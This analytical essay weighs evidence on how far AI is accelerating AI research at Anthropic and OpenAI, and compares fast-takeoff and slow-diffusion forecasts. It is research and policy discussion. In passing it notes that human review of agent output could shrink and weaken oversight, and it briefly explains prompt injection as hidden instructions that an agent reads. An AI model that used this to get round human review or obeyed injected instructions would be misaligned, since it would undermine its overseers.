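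Mowshowitz thinks progress is now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, but METR's figure must be converted before it can be compared with the scenario. METR measured overall progress, while the scenario's research speed-up covers only algorithms, which account for about half of overall progress. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra progress in METR's central estimate, it raised overall progress by a factor of 1.8. Algorithms would then have to be improving 2.6 times as fast as without AI. By the same calculation, the speed-up in algorithms would be about 1.5 if METR's overall figure is 1.3, and about 4.2 if it is 3.

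The central estimate falls between the scenario's figures for early 2026 (1.5) and January 2027 (3), which puts Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule. But METR's range runs from many months behind that schedule to several months ahead. Earlier in 2026, the scenario's authors had estimated a much larger gap.

The estimate is also compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor have written, because METR's index measures progress on the kind of well-specified tasks they consider a poor guide to how useful AI is elsewhere. A doubling is harder to reconcile with the joint statement's forecast that partial automation would speed up research only moderately, but the statement gives no number for "moderately".

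### Why most of the work can involve AI while progress only doubles

AI takes part in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research, yet METR's central estimate of the acceleration is only a factor of 2. Both can be true because the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast as before. Claude also helps with most of the rest, but a person has to direct it closely, so the gain per task is smaller.

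The same reasoning can reconcile METR's estimate with what employees report. Suppose employees work 12 times as fast on the tasks they use AI for, and those tasks used to take up 55 percent of their time. If the other 45 percent takes as long as before, they finish the whole job twice as fast. An employee who remembers mainly the tasks that went well might sincerely report working 12 times as fast.

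Anthropic's October study found that the company's agents spend about 80 percent of each session waiting for a person to answer a question, give feedback or approve something, Business Today reported. Employees used 10 percent of their AI sessions to set up, direct and supervise agents in autumn 2025, and 22 percent in spring 2026. On some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week. Anthropic had already said in June that human review of code had become a bottleneck, and that employees were producing far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

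These limits could weaken. Employees might stop reading most of what agents produce, which would speed up research but reduce oversight. An automated reviewer already checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs. The company tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. It is useful support for human reviewers, but would have missed most of those bugs.

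Computing power is another limit. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Its researchers were using more agents but also had far more computing power, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects. It expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and says overall progress probably won't increase as fast as measures such as the number of experiments.

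Anthropic argues that AI progress could accelerate further even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, because fundamental new ideas are rare in AI and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI can already do much of that work. METR's finding fits this argument, since progress sped up while people were still making the most important decisions. METR was also told that the acceleration came mainly from AI helping people, though it saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more.

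METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore lack the evidence most relevant to how long the acceleration could last.

### What the companies chose to leave out

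Both companies published most of these figures voluntarily and chose which ones to release. OpenAI gave no estimate of its research speed-up, saying only that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research. Anthropic's June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and Tom's Hardware noted that they appeared days after the company had filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has a reason to advertise how productive its AI makes people.

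It also has a reason to play down the speed-up, because a high figure could trigger commitments in its own safety policy or attract regulators. The two versions of Anthropic's August report suggest that something besides investors' enthusiasm influences what it discloses. A company can leave readers with too low an estimate without printing a false number, by omitting how uncertain the number is. METR doesn't claim that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone.

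Outsiders also can't easily compare the companies. OpenAI counts the running time of all agents in its research organisation, which includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Anthropic's ratio of six covers only agents that employees direct themselves, so it doesn't show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI. Both companies have begun to use Epoch AI's classifications, Anthropic to rate how independently AI works and OpenAI to sort agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. If each company published both classifications, readers could at least compare how far each kind of work had been automated.

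The companies have nevertheless disclosed some information that they might have been expected to keep private. Chan and colleagues rated the division of computing power as highly sensitive, yet OpenAI described how its use shifted after it restricted its Astra models on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with those models fell by 59.2 percent. Use for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. The company had mostly moved the computing power to other models, but someone who saw only the first figure would have thought that its research had slowed sharply.

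OpenAI also argued that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This goes further than the joint statement, which would require disclosure only about safety measures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on the same weekend for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's support for a reporting duty will be easier to judge once a bill specifies what the company would have to report.

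METR's assessment shows how much a company's choice of models can change the result. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Adding data from unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and outsiders know about them only because Anthropic let METR see their scores.

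### What outside evaluators can see and publish

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down and committed to letting outside evaluators work inside his company. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems, data and internal processes comparable to that of its employees.

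METR's November assessment did not result from that pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had begun the work with METR well before the pledge, and that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The assessment can still give some idea of what such evaluators might achieve and what conditions a company might set.

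METR received scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, staff surveys and data on the amount of code. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and worked closely with two of the company's researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it free access to their models.

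In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted material. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

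The second reason deserves some weight because both camps have cause to worry about a race. But it is a stronger reason to withhold a description of what caused the speed-up than to withhold evidence about whether progress will soon meet a bottleneck, and Anthropic removed some of both. Anthropic could give a government the full report without showing competitors what caused the speed-up. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

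In an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report. They relied solely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms for future work because Anthropic had hired them before announcing that it would give independent evaluators greater access.

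In these two cases, the reviewers who saw more had to leave out most of their best evidence, while the others could publish everything they wrote. Embedded evaluators with the same access as employees would learn even more, so how much the public learns from them will depend heavily on who decides what they may publish. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon release its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy.

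## What a report would have to show to change either side's view

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Five days later, the AI Futures Project responded with new forecasts in an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to react to such a figure, because their forecast depends mostly on what happens once AI leaves the laboratory. Members of both camps have said what would change their minds, but they look for different things, and some of their conditions are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been met.

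### What would change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement, their broadest condition for changing their view, would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. They add in *AI as Normal Technology* that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

This condition would be hard to apply to company reports. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, so they name no level of automation that would count as self-improvement. In a passage the AI Futures Project quotes from their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also write that their argument for slow impact is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that self-improvement would also follow the usual patterns of diffusion.

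These statements are consistent if self-improvement would make the thesis less likely without refuting it. But then, even if a company reported that AI had made its research ten times as fast, most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case would still hold until the effects appeared elsewhere.

Narayanan gave Cotra more practical answers in April 2025. Besides the rapid handover of authority inside AI companies, he named several results that would count against his view:

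- An agent that could reliably do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- A general assistant, by 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. He counted about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application, it would significantly change his assessment.
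- A real-world skill that developers had built mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and talking to a client and then drafting an effective legal complaint.
- Better reasoning that made up for a poor grasp of context. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with new models and lets the model go first, so he always wins. When he asked one model why he was so good, it suggested that he could read robot minds.

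All four results concern reliability or the transfer of skills to unfamiliar work, not the speed of AI research. Narayanan cares a lot about the harm errors can do. An agent that writes a research summary can be useful despite its mistakes, because a person can correct them before acting, while an agent that spends money may do damage at once. He would therefore learn more from an AI company's records of its purchasing agents than from its records of its coding agents.

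A useful report would show how often an AI agent bought the wrong thing and how often somebody stopped it from doing so. The number of purchases wouldn't be enough. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* in November 2026 that commerce through AI agents was rising rapidly, but purchases can rise while people still check every order.

A few more years without a reliable assistant would be much weaker evidence than the arrival of one, because both sides' forecasts allow for that delay. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, none of the authors expected to be very surprised if AI still made serious booking errors at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* authors thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

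Narayanan and Kapoor have also made two predictions that outsiders can test without company data. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think extra computation won't give AI the decisive advantage in forecasting that it gives in chess, because a good team with simple tools can already get nearly everything out of the available data.

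A contest between AI and a human team needs careful rules, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI tools as part of what makes people capable. If the human team may use the same AI as its opponent, AI can improve greatly without ever winning. Even if the human team clearly lost, the result would mainly undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already close to the limit in these tasks, and would provide little evidence about how quickly AI spreads.

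Narayanan and Kapoor's planned early-warning system would test their view in two stages. They write that once agents cross one of its capability thresholds, their claims about other barriers will face a much harder test. Their view would be supported if the effects then took many years to arrive, but hard to maintain if the effects came within months.

### What the AI Futures Project tracks

The AI Futures Project forecasts several distinct milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. Another is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to strong AGI and should come later.

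The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) uses three measures to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The others are the leading AI company's revenue and the coding speed-up, which is how much faster AI makes engineers at AI companies. The forecasters give the coding speed-up the most weight because they can say roughly what value would amount to an Automated Coder. They aren't sure that any finite time horizon would.

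Their simplest model assumes that the excess speed-up, meaning the part above 1, grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the current speed-up was 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive when the speed-up reached 20. On those guesses, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028.

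| Current coding speed-up | Time for the excess to double | Months until a speed-up of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 26 |
| 2 | 8 months | 34 |

An error of half a point in the current speed-up shifts the date by only five months, while a slower doubling shifts it by more than a year. A single figure from a company would therefore help much less than the same measure reported over several quarters.

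Kokotajlo had little to base these inputs on. He treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible speed-up, based on METR's trials with outside programmers. The speed-up reported in surveys of Anthropic's employees had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. He lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the earlier trend, and then to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If a company measured the speed-up well and often, its results could replace much of this guesswork.

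### How the fast-takeoff forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records how its authors' median forecasts for AGI changed after *AI 2027* appeared. AGI here means AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds the April 2026 revision.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons given |
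|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the group's model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were moving somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
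| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding agents |

Some newspapers made the 2025 revisions look larger than they were by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with a median or a model output from the new one.

Forecasts for coding alone moved in the same directions. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. A large part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

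Most of the reasons the forecasters gave in April came from measurements. METR had revised its time-horizon tests, and newly tested models stayed on the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Nine months after its release, Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. The forecasters also gave a little weight to AI company researchers' repeated predictions that automated research would come soon.

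Kokotajlo revised his forecast partly on judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, or a third of his revision.

These forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. Much of the shift towards later dates came from correcting and rebuilding their own models, so the 2025 revisions are weaker evidence of slow AI progress than they first appear.

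Company figures and outside assessments seem to have affected people differently. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions after METR's November report go in the right direction, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he complains that many people should have made them months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks what anyone expected METR to find. (He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project does.) His complaint is reasonable when applied to readers who already believed the companies. Others had reason to doubt figures drawn from staff polls and ratings by the companies' own models, and could learn from evaluators who had not expected to find much acceleration.

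### How far a result should move a reader

Mowshowitz's complaint depends on a general rule. A result should change someone's mind only if it was more likely on one view than on the other. If *p* is the reader's probability for the fast view, *a* is how likely the result is on that view and *b* is how likely it is on the slow view, then:

new probability of the fast view = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

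All the percentages in the following example are invented, and it assumes for simplicity that one of the two views is right.

| Reader's starting probability for the fast view | Result | Likelihood on the fast view | Likelihood on the slow view | New probability for the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | AI writes a high share of a company's code | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| 20% | Research speed doubles and stays there | 60% | 10% | 60% |
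| 70% | A year of high automation brings no acceleration | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The first figure comes from counting outcomes in 100 imagined futures. The fast view is right in 20 of them, and AI writes most of the code in 18 of those. The slow view is right in the other 80, and AI writes most of the code in 64 of those. AI therefore writes most of the code in 82 futures, and the fast view is right in 18 of them, or 22 percent. Knowing that AI writes most of the code hardly helps the reader choose between the two views, because it is likely under both.

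A lasting doubling of research speed is six times as likely on the fast view as on the slow view, so it raises the same reader's probability for the fast view from 20 to 60 percent. The reader in the last row starts out leaning strongly towards the fast view. High automation without acceleration is three and a half times as likely on the slow view, so this reader should now think the slow view somewhat more probable.

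In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball describes two outcomes that could follow once AI does most AI engineering. The automation could be hugely important but leave the field's basic dynamics unchanged, or it could begin something altogether new. He writes that nobody knows which to expect.

The example also shows why regular reports matter. If a lasting doubling is 60 percent likely on the fast view and 10 percent likely on the slow one, then the lack of one is 40 percent likely on the fast view and 90 percent likely on the slow one. A reliable report of no doubling would therefore lower the first reader's probability for the fast view from 20 percent to 10. If the company published nothing, and would have done so whether or not a doubling had occurred, the reader would stay at 20 percent.

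Errors in a company's report weaken it as evidence. Suppose that flattering surveys and bad measurement make a company 30 percent likely to report a doubling even if the slow view is right. The report would then raise a reader's confidence in the fast view only to 33 percent. If an auditor could rule out those errors, the reader's confidence would rise to 60 percent, without any change in the company's research.

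Readers can also count the same evidence twice. A company's share of AI-written code, the running time of its agents and its spending on AI all tend to rise together, so someone who applied the formula separately to each could become very confident from what is really one observation.

Real results are harder to interpret than the example because neither side has published odds for them. METR's central estimate of about a doubling would be strong evidence against the slow view only if people who hold that view had considered a doubling unlikely.

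### Five observations that could separate the camps

The table applies the same reasoning to five things a company could report. "Stated" means members of the camp have described the expectation themselves, and "inferred" means it follows from their arguments.

| Observation | Slow-diffusion camp expects | Fast-takeoff camp expects | How it should move a reader | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
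| Research progress at fixed computing power | Moderate acceleration before strong AGI (stated) | Moderate acceleration until AI fully automates AI research, then a dramatic rise (stated) | Towards the fast view if progress keeps accelerating; towards the slow view if it stays steady despite high automation | Gains from better data or human ideas; one unusually good model |
| New human bottlenecks | People keep moving to work AI can't yet do (stated) | AI eventually takes over that work too, including the choice of experiments (stated) | Towards the slow view if new human tasks keep appearing; towards the fast view if the remaining ones disappear | Staff who approve work they no longer understand |
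| Authority given to AI systems | Organisations hand over costly decisions slowly (stated) | AI companies hand them over quickly (inferred) | Towards the fast view if AI soon makes costly decisions well without review | Companies that take more risk under competitive pressure |
| Gap between internal and released models | Companies keep releasing models, because much learning requires outside use (stated) | The best models stay inside for longer (stated, in the *AI 2027* scenario) | Towards the fast view if the gap in ability widens | Delays for safety tests or for lack of computing power |
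| Success in fields outside AI research | AI succeeds field by field, after learning from real use (stated) | AI succeeds rapidly in many fields once it has automated its own research (stated) | Towards the fast view if AI does well in unfamiliar fields with little new data | Fields with easily checked answers; unreported human help |

Evidence about research progress and human bottlenecks is mostly relevant to whether AI can accelerate its own development, while evidence about AI's authority and its success in other fields is more directly relevant to diffusion. A report limited to research speed could therefore change the fast-takeoff camp's dates a great deal but hardly change Narayanan and Kapoor's views. They would want to know what AI did in the company's legal, sales and purchasing departments.

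OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a measure of research progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same and proposed the figure as a way to pace AI development. A company can also lower perplexity by spending more on training, so readers would need to know the computing power used for each figure to separate better research from bigger budgets.

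Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still want other evidence. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they suggest judging progress by how often new central ideas replace old ones. They write that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, yet the transformer has dominated the field for most of a decade. AI could lower perplexity quickly by refining the transformer, and the fast-takeoff camp would count that as acceleration, but it would not require the kind of new idea Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

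Evidence on bottlenecks is already mixed. The AI Futures Project's August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. The tasks had answers that the testers could verify, and the group had not published its results. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, poor research judgement was the main reason both papers failed. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, thinks coding might soon depend on whether AI reasons soundly and does what people intend. If these qualities improve more slowly than technical skill, the coding speed-up could level off.

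Counting completed tasks can hide this kind of change. Steve Newman proposed a milestone based on the share of current problems on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code, that AI solves instead of people. Cotra discussed this milestone with Narayanan. Once AI can solve a type of problem, people use it for every problem of that type, so the problems still open are the ones it can't solve. A company's list of unsolved research problems could look equally long every year while AI took over more of the work.

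Narayanan told Cotra that he thought companies were unlikely to concentrate on AI research and neglect products, because he believes much of the learning has to happen through deployment. His view would be harder to defend if a report showed that a company's internal models kept getting better at practical work they had never done for outside users. A long delay before a model's release wouldn't by itself prove him wrong.

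Success outside AI research is the easiest evidence to overrate. Mowshowitz also reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is remarkable evidence of what AI can do, and it counts against the joint statement's forecast about new science. But a computer can check every line of a Lean proof, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Narayanan's conditions concern work where feedback is slow and errors do serious harm, so a reliable AI legal assistant would test his view better than another theorem would.

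### Whether either side can explain any result away

One objection is that neither camp has to accept an unwelcome result. Participants at the CSET workshop found that each side could treat contrary data as temporary, and both camps have since shown other ways to discount it.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers who share their picture of technology find their thesis "almost tautological". They say it is as much a prescription as a prediction, and they offer no long-range scenarios. A thesis this broad is compatible with many surprising developments. They do say that strong AGI within a decade would defeat it, but that is a distant limit.

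The AI Futures Project gives dates, which makes its forecasts easier to check. But since August 2026 it has stated that the dates apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or a company slows the work, a missed date does not show that the forecast was wrong. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but readers can check the forecasts only if they know when companies held back and by how much.

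A slow year could also make the forecast harder to refute. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its uncertainty should usually shrink as data comes in, but might grow if the Automated Coder seemed further off, because the probability would be spread over more years. This is mathematically sound, but it means disappointing results can make a fairly precise forecast vague.

The same record can also leave very different impressions depending on which measures are used. In April the forecasters estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in August at 70 to 90 percent. Second Thoughts objects that the 65 percent came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in practice. The forecasters' own estimate of the research speed-up was only 17 percent of the predicted value.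 They reply that part of this shortfall exists because they have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

Writing predictions down beforehand removes some of this freedom. Kokotajlo did this in 2021 in an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenues, speed-up from AI and public opinion, and in February it graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025.

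The August grading of the scenario includes clear misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects and making computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters doubted this had happened. Their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, but they felt that attention had grown and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. When a reader objected that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, one of them agreed that people who knew nothing else should do the same. If the forecasters had not recorded a prediction, their impression might have gone unchallenged.

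Both camps would have to give odds on the same outcome, because if only one makes a prediction, the other may expect the same thing. Narayanan says claims like his, that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress, are too broad for a yes-or-no question. He proposed to Cotra that people with different worldviews choose a set of indicators and predictions, collect the data, and then use human judgement to decide which worldview fits better. This would prevent them from choosing the indicators after seeing the results, though they could still dispute the verdict.

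People can also weigh the same evidence differently, even with registration. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together on one model, yet a reader of the August update pointed out that their forecasts were no closer than before and asked which milestones would settle the difference. Lifland called the situation "somewhat concerning". Kokotajlo had become somewhat more confident because his estimates from time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue all produced nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

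The two camps could register a short test of their views. For example, each could give its odds that an independent auditor will find that, in every quarter of 2027, research at a particular company went at least three times as fast as it would have without AI. They would have to agree on the auditor's method, whether a deliberate slowdown cancels the test, and what happens if the company stops providing data partway through, since it might do so just as the results became informative.
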